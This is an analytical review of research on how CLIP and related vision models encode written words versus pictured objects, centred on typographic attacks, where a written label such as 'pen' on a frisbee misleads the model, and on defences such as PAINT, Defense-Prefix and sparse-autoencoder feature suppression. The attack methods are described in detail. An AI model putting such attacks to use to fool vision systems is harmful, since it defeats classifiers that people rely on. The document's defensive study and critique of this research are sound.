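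An attack can succeed on spelling alone. If the text encoder's vector for the class name "goose" reflects its letters, an image with "goose" written on it can match the caption without resembling a photograph of a goose. Attack success rates are therefore weak evidence about which of the three is responsible.

### Matching photographs to images of words

Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, used only the image encoder to test whether the embedding of a written word reflects the object it names. They used ViT-B/32, whose image embedding has 512 numbers. They rendered each class name as text on a white background, embedded these word images, and assigned each photograph to the word image with the most similar embedding. A photograph of a playground counted as correct if its closest match was the image of the word "playground".

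CLIP correctly classified 15.58% of photographs on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories, and 10.58% on ImageNet. Guessing would give about 0.27% and 0.1%. With the text encoder restored and the same plain labels, CLIP scored 37.25% and 56.72%. So a photograph tends to lie closer to its written name than to other names, but this tendency is much weaker than the match between photographs and captions.

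Photographs of shops, stations and bakeries often contain writing. The researchers do not report removing such photographs, so some of the matches may be between one piece of writing and another.

### Strings that can be spelled but mean nothing

The second test uses images of text alone, without photographs. Materzyńska and colleagues made 20,000 images of real English words and 20,000 images of nonsense strings of three to eight random letters. CLIP had to match each image to the text embedding of the correct string, chosen from all the strings in the set. They also tested the reverse, matching each string to its image.

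| Search | Real words (20,000 candidates) | Nonsense strings (20,000 candidates) | Both together (40,000 candidates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image to text | 76.38% | 61.77% | 60.66% |
| Text to image | 91.46% | 79.19% | 75.97% |

A random guess among 20,000 candidates is right 0.005% of the time. Nonsense strings such as "vfnpcd" can be spelled but have no meaning, so an embedding that stored only what words mean would have nothing to store for them. CLIP's embedding must therefore contain information about the letters themselves. The text encoder must represent letters too, and it can do so for a string it has never met because, as *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) explains, it splits its input into subwords. This turns an unfamiliar string into a sequence of familiar fragments.

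The test does not show how exactly the embedding captures spelling, because the study gives one score for strings of all lengths. There are only 17,576 possible three-letter strings. If a sixth of the nonsense strings had three letters, each of these would differ by one letter from about 14 others in the set, and CLIP would have to read all three letters to pick the right one. A random eight-letter string almost never has such a close match, so CLIP could identify it from a few letters.

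Materzyńska and colleagues take the result to suggest that CLIP processes letters separately from their meaning. That follows for nonsense strings, which have no meaning to process, but not for real words. A network could piece together "vfnpcd" from fragments and still recognise "spider" as a whole word with a meaning. CLIP also scored about 15 points higher on real words, which either familiarity or meaning could explain.

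### Projections that keep or discard spelling

Materzyńska and colleagues kept CLIP's weights fixed and trained two linear projections to find out whether spelling can be separated from the rest of the embedding. Each projection is a matrix *W* that turns the 512 numbers of an embedding into a shorter list of *k* numbers. The "learn to spell" projection was meant to keep information about written words and discard information about pictured objects, and the "forget to spell" projection was meant to do the reverse.

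The training data consisted of sets of five items. For a photograph of a cat and the word "garden", the five would be:

- the photograph of the cat;
- the caption "an image of a cat";
- an image of the word "garden" on a white background;
- the string "garden" as text;
- the photograph of the cat with "garden" written on it.

The photographs came from ImageNet. Half of the sets used real words from a list of about 200,000, and the other half used nonsense strings.

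Six pairs of these items should be similar under one projection and dissimilar under the other. Three pairs share the picture: the plain photograph with its caption, the photograph with writing on it with the same caption, and the two photographs with each other. The other three share the word: the word image with its string, the photograph with writing on it with the word image, and the same photograph with the string. Each pair has a contrastive loss of the kind that OpenAI used to train CLIP. For a batch of *n* = 128 pairs (*u<sub>j</sub>*, *v<sub>j</sub>*), it has the form

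$$L(u,v) = -\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{j}\left[\log\frac{e^{s\,\text{sim}(Wu_j,\,Wv_j)}}{\sum_k e^{s\,\text{sim}(Wu_j,\,Wv_k)}} + \log\frac{e^{s\,\text{sim}(Wu_j,\,Wv_j)}}{\sum_k e^{s\,\text{sim}(Wu_k,\,Wv_j)}}\right]$$

The loss is small when each item is more similar to its own partner than to the other items in the batch. If *L*<sub>1</sub>, *L*<sub>2</sub> and *L*<sub>6</sub> are the losses for the pairs that share a picture, and *L*<sub>3</sub>, *L*<sub>4</sub> and *L*<sub>5</sub> those for the pairs that share a word, the full objective for "learn to spell" is

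$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{spell}} = L_3 + L_4 + L_5 - L_1 - L_2 - L_6 + \gamma\,\lVert I - WW^{T}\rVert$$

The minus signs push partners with the same picture apart. For "forget to spell", the signs of all six losses change.

The last term, the orthogonality term (*γ* = 0.5), is zero when the rows of *W* have length one and are at right angles to one another. Such a matrix keeps some directions of the embedding and drops the rest, without stretching anything. With *k* = 512 it can only rotate the embedding, which leaves every similarity unchanged, so any improvement at a smaller *k* must come from dropping directions.

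Materzyńska and colleagues tried projections with 32 to 512 dimensions for "learn to spell". Retrieval of nonsense strings was best at 64 dimensions and got steadily worse with fewer or more. For "forget to spell", 256 dimensions worked best. They tried different combinations of the six losses and chose the ones that worked best. The final "learn to spell" projection uses all three word losses and one picture loss, and the final "forget to spell" projection uses all three picture losses and one word loss.

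| Task | CLIP (512) | Learn to spell (64) | Forget to spell (256) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph to its class name | 56.72% | 0.19% | 50.37% |
| Photograph with a real or nonsense word on it, to its class name | 33.04% | 0.13% | 40.62% |
| Image of a real word to the word | 76.27% | 91.89% | 1.39% |
| Image of a nonsense string to the string | 61.88% | 88.15% | 0.09% |
| Photograph with a real word on it, to the word | 62.57% | 90.30% | 0.18% |
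| Photograph with a real word on it, to the same photograph without it | 89.97% | 1.21% | 97.84% |

The 64 dimensions work better than the whole embedding for recognizing written words, but they retain almost nothing about pictured objects. Object classification accuracy is 0.19%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing. This is partly because training discouraged the dimensions from encoding pictures, but a version trained with only a single word loss still reached just 0.99%. So a small part of the embedding carries spelling, and the objects in a photograph hardly affect it.

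The words in the validation sets did not appear in training, so the projection could not have memorised them. The projection also worked on IIIT5K, a set of words cropped from real photographs. CLIP chose the right word from a list of 1,000 for 69.43% of these images with the full embedding and for 64.56% with the 64-dimensional projection. Without the orthogonality term, the projection's accuracy fell to 44.80%.

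The results for "forget to spell" are less clean. It raised accuracy on photographs with writing by 7.6 points but lowered it on ordinary photographs by 6.4 points. Writing still reduced its accuracy by almost 10 points, compared with about 24 for CLIP. The written strings in this test were random, so they seldom named a competing class. They still lowered CLIP's accuracy, so writing can harm recognition even when it doesn't name another class.

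The table suggests that CLIP's image embedding holds more about a written word than its spelling. After "forget to spell", CLIP matched real words about 15 times as often as nonsense strings (1.39% against 0.09%). A variant trained without any word loss showed a similar gap (8.47% against 0.5%). Such gaps would be expected if the projection removed spelling but kept word meaning. The researchers do not discuss them, and other explanations are possible, such as the text encoder representing familiar words more distinctly.

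Materzyńska and colleagues then used the projections to steer an image generator, which adjusts a picture until its CLIP embedding matches that of a prompt. Text-recognition software found the prompt word in the pictures at a 54.92% higher rate with "learn to spell" than with "forget to spell". Pictures made from nonsense prompts with "forget to spell" still contained a writing-like texture, though it looked more like Asian scripts than Latin letters. The projection seems to have removed information about which letters are present more thoroughly than information that writing is present. In the terms of the paired test, what remains is closer to text-form features than to word features.

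For the last test, the researchers photographed 20 real objects with eight written labels, making 180 images according to the paper's text and 200 according to a caption. CLIP named the true object in 49.4% of the images, and the "forget to spell" projection did so in 77.2%. The improvement on rendered text carries over to photographs of labels, which the training data did not include. Several later studies use these photographs as a benchmark.

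### What a trained projection can establish

These results show that someone who knows which images contain which words can find directions in the embedding that isolate either spelling or pictured objects. They do not show that CLIP itself keeps the two apart, since zero-shot classification compares the whole embedding with the caption, including the spelling directions, and no later step removes them. The two projections were also trained separately, and the orthogonality term applies only within each matrix, so the 64 spelling dimensions need not be orthogonal to the 256 visual ones.

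An unsupervised dictionary may not separate pictures from written words the way a trained projection can. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and a picture of a cat adds (1, 1) to it while the written word "cat" adds (1, −1). These directions are at right angles, so a trained projection can keep the picture's contribution and remove the word's without any loss. But the first number rises by the same amount for both, as a mixed neuron's activation would.

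Suppose that a sparse autoencoder trains on images in which cats and the word "cat" mostly occur together, as on packets of cat food. The embedding of such an image is (2, 0). The autoencoder can rebuild it with one feature in the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 2. With a picture feature and a word feature of length one, it would need two activations of about 1.41, a total of 2.83. An L1 penalty grows with the total activation, and a top-k rule limits the number of active features, so both favour the single mixed feature. If the training images mostly show cats without writing, both favour the picture feature instead. Whether a dictionary separates written words from pictured objects can therefore depend on its training images, even though the embedding has not changed.

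Training a projection avoids this problem because each set of five items specifies which images share a word and which share a picture. The projection is therefore a good test of whether word and picture information can be separated, but it is of little help in predicting what a method without such labels will find.

### Word meaning in networks trained without captions

Materzyńska's matching test did not show how much of the link between a word and its picture came from writing in the photographs. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) studied this link with tighter controls and asked whether a network needs captions to learn it.

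They tested thirteen pretrained vision transformers and one untrained network as a baseline. Two of the pretrained models, CLIP-B with 16-pixel patches and Google's SigLIP2-B, had learned from images with captions. The other eleven had learned from images alone. Eight of these were DINO models (four sizes of DINOv3, three of DINOv2, and Web-DINO-1B), which learn by making one copy of a network agree with another about the same image. The other three were different sizes of MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image.

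The researchers rendered 1,481 words and names and 80 made-up words on the same 96 photographs, none of which contained other writing. The font, size, colour and position of the text varied between photographs but were the same for every word on a given photograph. Each word image had a control in which a patch of texture replaced the letters. The researchers made the patch by describing the lettering as a sum of waves and shuffling the waves' positions, which kept the size and a similar amount of fine detail but left no legible letters.

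If *f*(*x<sub>s</sub>* ⊕ *w*) is the network's vector for word *w* on photograph *s*, and *w̃<sub>s</sub>* is the scrambled version, the "word direction" is

$$\tau_w = \frac{1}{96}\sum_{s}\big[f(x_s \oplus w) - f(x_s \oplus \tilde w_s)\big] - m$$

where *m* is the average of the first term over all the words in the vocabulary. The first subtraction removes the photograph and the effect of having something pasted on it. The second removes what all the words have in common, which is roughly the response to lettering as such. In CLIP-B this shared part made up 27% of the average squared length of the word vectors before centring. The median across the fourteen networks was 88%. Most of CLIP-B's response to writing therefore depends on which word it is, while most of the other networks respond mainly to the presence of writing.

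The vectors come from the class token after the last layer, before CLIP projects it into the space it shares with captions. Materzyńska and colleagues used the embedding after this projection.

A word counted as related to its partner if the partner was among its ten nearest neighbours out of 1,560. To avoid mistaking similar spelling for similar meaning, the researchers checked that words in a meaning pair shared about as many letters as random words of the same length. They also tested whether a word's direction matched photographs of the object it names. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they averaged the vectors of about 50 photographs and subtracted the average over all classes. Then, for 200 class names, they ranked the 1,000 results by similarity to the name's word direction.

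| Target among the ten nearest | CLIP-B | SigLIP2-B | DINOv3-H | DINOv3-7B | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 55.0% | 18.3% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 1.7% |
| Synonym | 20.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Word that differs by one letter | 85.3% | 94.7% | 60.7% | 62.0% | 33.3% |
| Photographs of the named class | 85.5% | 63.0% | 64.5% | 32.5% | 0.5% |

CLIP-B represents spelling most strongly. It placed a synonym closer than a word with one changed letter in only 13 of 150 cases, so a word like "torch" will usually lie nearer to "touch" than to "flashlight". The closest words to "porsche" were "porch", "perch" and "epoch". CLIP-B also represents word meaning, as the capitals show, but patchily. Text encoders given the same words as text placed the synonym closer in 69% to 74% of cases.

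Object meaning in CLIP-B is much stronger than word meaning. The photographs of the right class ranked first out of 1,000 for at least half of the names. The score barely changed, at 85.1%, when the researchers rebuilt the class averages from photographs without detected text, so writing in the photographs cannot explain the score. This supports the claim that the word "tiger" and pictures of tigers shift CLIP's class token in a similar direction.

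The average cosine similarity between a word direction and its class was 0.237 in CLIP-B. Squaring this shows that only about 6% of the word direction, measured by squared length, lies along the average picture of the thing. Much of the rest presumably encodes spelling. This reconciles two findings that seem to conflict. The small shared component is enough to make the right class stand out among 1,000, and the large remainder gives a trained projection plenty to separate.

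The shared component appears late. One layer before the end of CLIP-B, the cosine similarity was only 0.036, and the right class was among the ten nearest for 5.5% of names, compared with 85.5% at the final layer. These figures cover only the class token, so the patch tokens may contain the connection earlier. Still, the figures suggest that a dictionary for layer 11 could contain clearly separate word and object features while one for layer 12 contained more mixed ones. Researchers have trained dictionaries at several layers of CLIP, and a result at one layer may not hold at the next.

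The results for DINOv3 weaken Goh and colleagues' explanation of multimodal neurons, which rests on training with captions. DINOv3-H was trained without captions, yet its matched similarity of 0.234 is about the same as CLIP-B's, so captions are evidently not the only way a model can learn to connect a written word with the thing it names. Gjølbye and colleagues do not know how DINOv3 learned the connection. Its training images come mainly from public Instagram posts, where writing often appears beside what it describes and several words may occur together in one image. Scale alone does not explain it, since DINOv2-G and Web-DINO-1B each have at least a billion parameters and showed no such alignment.

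### Two written clues on one image

Besides testing single words with nearest neighbours, Gjølbye and colleagues asked whether two words on the same image suggest a third more clearly than either does alone. For example, "input" and "sound" together suggest "microphone", but "sound" alone could equally suggest "speaker", and "input" alone could suggest "camera", "keyboard" or "sensor".

The researchers arranged such words in grids, with two broad clues ("input" and "output") along one side and four narrow ones ("sound", "picture", "text", "motion") along the other. Each combination of a broad and a narrow clue has one target word, so a grid has eight targets. The main analysis used twelve grids, or 96 targets. For each target, the researchers rendered the clues on the same 96 photographs in four versions, with both clues intact, only the narrow one scrambled, only the broad one scrambled,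 and both scrambled. They then subtracted the vector for the version with both scrambled.

The score for a version is its similarity to the target word minus its average similarity to the competing words. The researchers measured the contribution of "input" by comparing "microphone" with "speaker", which shares the clue "sound", and calculating how much the score rose when "input" became legible. They measured the contribution of "sound" by comparing "microphone" with the three other input devices. If the network uses both words, both gains must be positive. A single comparison with all seven alternatives would not show this, because "sound" alone rules out six of them.

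Only CLIP-B had a statistically significant gain from both clues after correction for testing thirteen networks. SigLIP2-B came close, with both gains probably above zero. For DINOv3-H and DINOv3-7B, only the narrow clue seemed to help. No network showed a significant contribution beyond the sum of the two separate clues. Adding up the two words' meanings would therefore be enough to explain CLIP's result, and there is no evidence here that it combines the words into a phrase.

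This is evidence about word meaning, since "input" and "sound" do not spell "microphone", but it is limited. The target was the written word "microphone", not a photograph of one, so the test does not connect the clues to the object. Words that often appear together in CLIP's training images could produce the same gains, and twelve hand-made grids are a small sample. CLIP-B's advantage over DINOv3 may come from its training captions, which give it more chances to learn which written words go together, but the study did not test that explanation.

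### Colour words in the wrong ink

Goh and colleagues found that CLIP makes many errors on Stroop images, such as the word "blue" in red ink. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, studied how ViT-B/32's image embedding represents this conflict. They wrote ten colour words in each of the same ten colours on a white background. Word and ink agree in 10 of the resulting images and conflict in the other 90.

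For each conflicting image, they compared the image embedding with the text embeddings of two single words, the written word and the name of the ink colour. The image embedding was closer to the written word in 87 of the 90 cases. Using full captions about the ink colour helped only a little. With captions such as "The text is written in red color", CLIP chose the right ink for 18 of the 90 images, while with captions such as "The text says red", it chose the right word for 88.

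Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025), in *Color in Visual-Language Models*, had found a similar imbalance on a much larger set, with many fonts, sizes and positions. On white backgrounds, CLIP answered with the colour the word named in 81.1% of cases and with the colour of the ink in 16.7%. They also showed CLIP plain shapes on plain backgrounds. When only the background had a colour other than black, white or grey, CLIP named that colour in 99.74% of cases, so its trouble with ink comes from competition with the word rather than a lack of colour information.

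The 87 cases do not show whether CLIP responds to the word's spelling or its meaning. The text embedding of "blue" represents both the four letters and the colour, so an image with "BLUE" in red ink can match it through spelling alone. Teker and colleagues ran two controls that help to separate the two. In the first, they replaced the colour words with altered strings such as "GRIV" and offered only the ten colours as answers. CLIP now picked the ink colour in about 78% of the images. In the second, they wrote "zarp" in each ink and added "zarp" to the list of answers, and CLIP chose it every time.

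The second control is more telling because "zarp" has no colour meaning, yet it beat the ink colour completely once it was offered as an answer. Letters alone can therefore produce the whole effect. The researchers also conclude that the preference for the word does not come from reasoning about colours. The written word "blue" may still have a colour meaning in the embedding. Testing this would mean checking whether the word in grey ink moves the embedding towards pictures of blue things, as Gjølbye and colleagues did for tigers and other classes.

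Teker and colleagues also edited embeddings by estimating a vector for each written word and each ink colour, then subtracting the old vector and adding a new one. Changing the word this way always made the embedding more similar to the new word's caption than to the old word's, but changing the ink succeeded in only 36.67% of cases. The word vectors were about twice as long as the ink vectors, and the ink vectors pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.79. This fits the lower success rate for ink, but the estimates need some caution because the paper describes them inconsistently. The main text says the vectors were built from all images with a given word or ink, whereas the appendix mentions only images in which the two agree. If only those images were used, the vector for red ink would also contain the word "red".

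The dominance of writing also has limits. When the letters were unreadable because they had the same colour as the background, CLIP always named the colour. On ten more realistic generated images, including a green stop sign and a red traffic light with the word "GO", it favoured the word in five and the colour or icon in the other five. Stroop images favour reading because they contain little besides a word. They also contain no objects, so they show how writing competes with colour but not how it competes with an object such as a cat.

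Arias and colleagues then sorted the neurons of CLIP's image encoder by their responses to Stroop images, and found three kinds of response that match ones in the paired test. Some neurons respond to any written word, and others to one colour word in any ink. A smaller number respond to a colour whether it appears as a written word, as ink or as a background. Neurons for colour words become more common in deeper layers, while those that respond to all forms of a colour appear in shallower layers than the multimodal neurons for people and things that Goh and colleagues described. The spelling information that Materzyńska and colleagues isolated with a trained projection is thus partly present in single neurons, while other neurons combine a word with its meaning.

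## Suppressing text features found by a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder produces many unlabelled features, unlike the projections that Materzyńska and colleagues trained, so anyone who wants to stop CLIP from reading must first find the ones that respond to writing. In April 2025, Joseph and colleagues looked for these features in ViT-B/32 by comparing each feature's activation on images with and without added text. They then switched off 495 features and tested whether CLIP named the pictured object more often.

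### Choosing 495 features out of 49,152

The vectors in ViT-B/32's residual stream have 768 numbers, and Joseph and colleagues gave each dictionary 64 times as many features, or 49,152. They trained dictionaries for every layer with one pass through ImageNet. Some use the L1 penalty, and others use the top-k rule with 64, 128 or 256 active features. For typographic attacks, they worked only with the last layer and did not specify which kind of dictionary they used.

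To choose the features, they took ImageNet-100, a collection of photographs from 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and made a copy of it with text pasted on every image. If *D* is the original collection and *D<sub>T</sub>* the copy with text, the rule selects the set

$$F = \big\{\, j \;:\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_T}[f_j(x)] > \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}[f_j(x)] + \tau \,\big\}$$

where *f<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) is the activation of feature *j* on input *x*, and 𝔼 is the average over a collection. In words, the rule selects a feature if adding text raises its average activation by more than the threshold *τ*, which was 1.

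Joseph and colleagues then enlarged the set, because the rule might have missed some features for text. They added every feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with that of a feature already selected. This brought the total to 495 features, about 1% of the dictionary, but the paper does not report how many came from each step. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 (one divided by the square root of 768). If all the directions in the dictionary were random, fewer than one of the 24 million or so pairs between 495 features and the whole dictionary would be expected to exceed 0.2. The added features therefore almost certainly have something in common with the selected ones, but it may not be much, since a cosine of 0.2 means that only 4% of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

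The researchers switched these features off by setting their activations to zero. If they had passed on only the dictionary's reconstruction, without the 495 features, CLIP would also have lost the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. The last-layer top-k dictionary with 64 active features explains only 78% of the variance in its activations.

The researchers chose the two thresholds, 1 and 0.2, by testing different values of each on validation images. In their other experiments, *τ* ranged from 0.000001 to 1. If they used the same range here, 1 was the highest value they tried, and a stricter threshold might have worked better.

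### Three sets of labelled photographs

Joseph and colleagues tested the method on three sets of photographs of objects with labels that name something else. Azuma and Matsui made the largest, RTA-100, for *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) because they considered the existing sets too small. They put tags on objects from 100 categories and took 1,000 photographs from distances of 10 centimetres to 2 metres. Each tag names another category in the set, such as "pen" on a frisbee. The font, tag colour and ink colour vary at random.

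Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, took 110 photographs of things with notes on them, such as a cat with a pink note that has the word "dog" on it. The set is called PAINT, which is also the name of the defence the researchers proposed.

The third set consists of the photographs of 20 labelled objects on which Materzyńska and colleagues tested their projection. Azuma and Matsui counted 171 photographs in 19 categories, compared with 180 photographs of 20 objects in the original paper. Both totals come to nine photographs per object. Eight labels per object would account for only eight of these, so the set may include one photograph of each object without a label.

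In Azuma and Matsui's tests, CLIP chooses from a list that contains both the object names and the words on the tags. Neither they nor Joseph and colleagues report how often CLIP recognises the same objects without labels. It is therefore unclear how many of the errors remaining at 72% accuracy come from the writing and how many CLIP would make anyway.

### Two defences that work without a dictionary

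The defence called PAINT ("patching with interpolation") changes the weights of the image encoder. Ilharco and colleagues first fine-tune the encoder on photographs with wrong class names added, while keeping the text encoder fixed. They then mix the original weights with the fine-tuned ones:

$$\theta_{\text{patch}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

The method uses a number *α* between 0 and 1, chosen on validation images to balance accuracy on the new task against accuracy on ordinary images. With the Large model, the method raised accuracy on the 110 photographs by 41 percentage points and lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. The training images were scenes, so the model had not been trained on the classes in the photographs. Larger models were more vulnerable to the attack, but also easier to repair.

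Defense-Prefix, Azuma and Matsui's own method, leaves both encoders as they are. It adds one learned vector to the caption, directly before the class name, as if the caption contained a new word: "a photo of a [DP] dog". Training adjusts the prefix so that a photograph of a dog with "mouse" written on it does not resemble "a photo of a [DP] mouse". If *I* is a clean photograph of class *c* and *Ī* the same photograph with a wrong class name added, the loss is

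$$L = -\log p_{\text{DP}}(c \mid \bar I) \;+\; 3\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid I)\,\|\,p_{\text{DP}}(\cdot \mid I)\big)$$

where *p* is the set of probabilities that CLIP gives with ordinary captions and *p*<sub>DP</sub> the set it gives with the prefix. The first term rewards the right answer on the attacked photograph. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, and it keeps the answers on clean photographs close to the original ones. Without it, average accuracy on ten clean datasets was 55.43%, compared with 60.91% for the full method.

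The prefix seems to make captions depend less on how class names are spelled. When Azuma and Matsui used CLIP to steer an image generator with the prompts "peas", "corn" and "flower", the pictures had those words written in them. With the prefix added, the pictures contained nonsense strings instead.

Defense-Prefix, a rival method, leaves the image encoder unchanged, so an apple with an "iPod" label has the same embedding with or without the defence. Object accuracy still rises, which shows that a defence can succeed without changing how CLIP encodes writing in images. The method depends on the user supplying class names, a practical limit that *QuISE* (2026) points out in presenting a later defence.

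Azuma and Matsui compared these defences with the projection on ViT-B/32. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Defence | Clean images (10 datasets) | Same datasets with text added | RTA-100 | PAINT photographs | 20-object photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.55 | 34.59 | 47.20 | 50.00 | 43.27 |
| "Forget to spell" projection | 49.50 | 37.44 | 57.60 | 55.45 | 77.78 |
| PAINT | 59.63 | 49.93 | 53.60 | 58.18 | 53.22 |
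| Defense-Prefix | 60.91 | 44.20 | 58.00 | 63.64 | 71.93 |

PAINT does best on text added to images by a program, which is also what it was trained on. The projection does best on the photographs its creators took, but it loses 12 points on clean images. Defense-Prefix does best on the other two sets of photographs and loses less than one point on clean images.

### The results and the claim to the state of the art

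Joseph and colleagues compared feature suppression with Defense-Prefix and with a combination of the two. Combining them is simple, because one changes the captions and the other changes the image encoder. These are their figures for object accuracy:

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT photographs | 20-object photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
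| Feature suppression | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

Suppressing the 495 features raised accuracy on all three sets. The gain was 25 percentage points on the 20-object photographs (about 45 of 180 images) and 6 points on RTA-100 (about 60 of 1,000), but only about five images on the PAINT photographs. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 percentage points, so the features were not very important for recognising ordinary photographs.

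The paper's abstract claims state-of-the-art performance in defending against typographic attacks. Feature suppression alone beat Defense-Prefix only on the PAINT photographs, by 0.67 to 0.66, a difference of one image in a set of 110. Defense-Prefix was ahead on the other two sets, by one and four percentage points. The claim holds for the two methods combined, but the combination tied with Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 and with feature suppression on the PAINT photographs. It clearly improved on both methods only on the small set of 20-object photographs, where it got about nine more images right than the better of the two.

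Joseph and colleagues treated Defense-Prefix as the state of the art and left the projection and the PAINT method out of their table. But in Azuma and Matsui's own comparison, the projection beat Defense-Prefix by almost six points on the 20-object photographs. The table also omits a defence based on preference optimisation, which *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (2024) had compared with these methods some months earlier.

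We cannot fill the gap by copying scores from one table into the other, because the two studies report different scores for CLIP without any defence. Azuma and Matsui measured 47.20% on RTA-100 and Joseph and colleagues 66%, on the same photographs and with the same size of model. For the 20-object photographs, the reported scores are 43.27%, 54% and, from Materzyńska and colleagues, 49.4%. Different caption templates could explain these differences, as could different lists of candidate answers, since a shorter list makes the task easier. Joseph and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, which on RTA-100 is 19 points, three times the gain from suppressing features.

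### What the selection rule can find

The results show that the 495 features matter to the attack but not what kind of features they are, though the selection rule gives some indication. Joseph and colleagues follow the set-up of Azuma and Matsui, who write a wrong class name from the dataset on each image. If the names are spread evenly over the 100 classes of ImageNet-100, the word "tiger" appears on 1% of the images, because photographs of tigers never get it and each of the others, 99% of the total, gets it with a probability of 1/99.

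Now take a word feature that has an activation of *a* on images with the written word "tiger" and zero on everything else. Adding text raises its average activation by

$$\frac{99}{100}\times\frac{1}{99}\times a = \frac{a}{100}$$

To pass the threshold of 1, the feature would need an activation above 100, which is probably far beyond normal. Joseph and colleagues found that artificially raising features to an activation of 150 was enough to reach the maximum effect, and they suspected that steering this strong pushes the network outside its usual range.

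A mixed feature does no better. Pictures of tigers also activate it, but both collections contain them, so their contribution cancels. If writing on a photograph of a tiger weakens the feature's response to the picture, the average rises by even less than *a*/100.

More generally, a feature passes if its activation times the share of attack words it responds to is greater than 1. The activations in this table are invented.

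| Feature responds to | Activation | Share of attacked images | Rise in average | Selected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lettering | 3 | 100% | 3 | yes |
| A letter group found in a fifth of the class names | 8 | 20% | 1.6 | yes |
| The written word "tiger" | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | no |
| The written word "tiger" and pictures of tigers | 20 | 1% | 0.2 | no |

The rule therefore favours text-form features and leaves out most word features and mixed features. This is an inference from the published formula, because Joseph and colleagues did not sort their features into kinds. Their illustrations fit the inference, since the images that most strongly activate the selected features have writing on them.

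The cosine step may bring some word features back, because a feature for the word "tiger" could share part of its direction with a feature for lettering in general. It could also bring in features for objects that often carry writing, such as packets or street signs. Without the numbers for each step or examples of the added features, we can't tell how often either happens.

The rule compares a picture alone with the same picture plus a word. It does not use scrambled letters or a patch of texture, so it also selects features that respond to any outlined, coloured mark on a photograph. An experimenter could find word features with the same images by comparing, for each class name, the images that carry that name with those that carry other names. The word feature for "tiger" would then rise by *a* instead of *a*/100. Separating word features from mixed ones would still require pictures of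 tigers without writing.

### Why removing text-form features might help

If the rule finds mainly text-form features, it is puzzling that the defence works at all, because the writing has already affected the class token by the last layer. According to their appendix, Joseph and colleagues trained their top-k residual-stream dictionaries on activations after each layer. An intervention there comes after the attention heads have copied information from the patches, so it can only subtract something from the result.

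A pure text-form feature has the same activation whatever word is written, so it adds the same vector to the class token each time. Suppose this vector raises the similarity to "goose" by 0.03 and to "cat" by 0.01. Removing it helps with a photograph of a cat labelled "goose", because "goose" loses more than "cat", but it does equal harm to a photograph of a goose labelled "cat". Apart from rescaling the vector, such a feature cannot push the answer towards whichever word is written. Over a balanced set of images, the benefit and harm of removing it should roughly cancel.

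So the 495 features probably carry some information about which word is present, and they could do so jointly even if none of them is a word feature. For example, a feature for one group of letters, another for long words and another for capital letters would together activate differently for "goose" and "cat". Removing them all would remove much of the evidence about the word. Alternatively, the cosine step may have added enough word features to account for the result.

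A constant vector could also help if the test is unbalanced. In RTA-100, the words on the tags are names of objects in the set, so every name can be a right or wrong answer. The 20-object photographs have only eight attack words. If the features push the embedding towards those eight labels in particular, for example because those words often appear in writing, removing the features would help on most photographs. This would fit the much larger gain on the 20-object photographs, though the sets differ in other ways too.

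If a family of letter features carries the written word, the dictionary does represent written text separately from pictured objects, but in pieces smaller than words. If the gain comes from a constant shift, its features capture only whether writing is present. One way to decide between these explanations would be to test whether a simple classifier can identify the word on an image from the activations of the 495 features alone.

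### Controls on other tasks

Joseph and colleagues used the same selection rule to remove misleading cues from two other classification tasks. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, CLIP classifies people as male or female, and the misleading cue is blond hair. In Waterbirds, a set of images of birds placed on new backgrounds, CLIP distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds, and the misleading cue is the background. The main measure is accuracy on the group of images that CLIP classifies least accurately, such as one combination of gender and hair colour.

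For these tasks they ran two controls: applying the rule to CLIP's own neurons instead of dictionary features, and switching off random units. Each figure below is the best result for any layer, from the version of the experiment that allowed a loss of up to four points in the other groups.

| Units switched off | Worst group in CelebA | Worst group in Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.78% | 22.43% |
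| Selected dictionary features | 86.67% | 36.60% |
| Selected neurons | 80.56% | 22.43% |
| Random dictionary features | 78.89% | 22.59% |

The dictionary features clearly did better than the neurons, but the numbers of images are small. The CelebA scores move in steps of about 0.56 points, which implies a group of 180 images, so the gain of nearly nine points amounts to 16 images. The random control is also weak, because most features are inactive on any given input and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. With 500 features active, a random 1% of the dictionary would include about five of them. A stricter control would pick random features that are active as often as the selected ones.

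The appendix gives full results for neurons and random features on CelebA and Waterbirds, but no such controls for the typographic attacks on labelled photographs. Switching off a well-chosen set of CLIP's own neurons might therefore defend against the attacks equally well. This is a serious possibility because some neurons in the last layer of RN50x4 respond to written words, and Arias and colleagues found neurons that respond to any writing at all.

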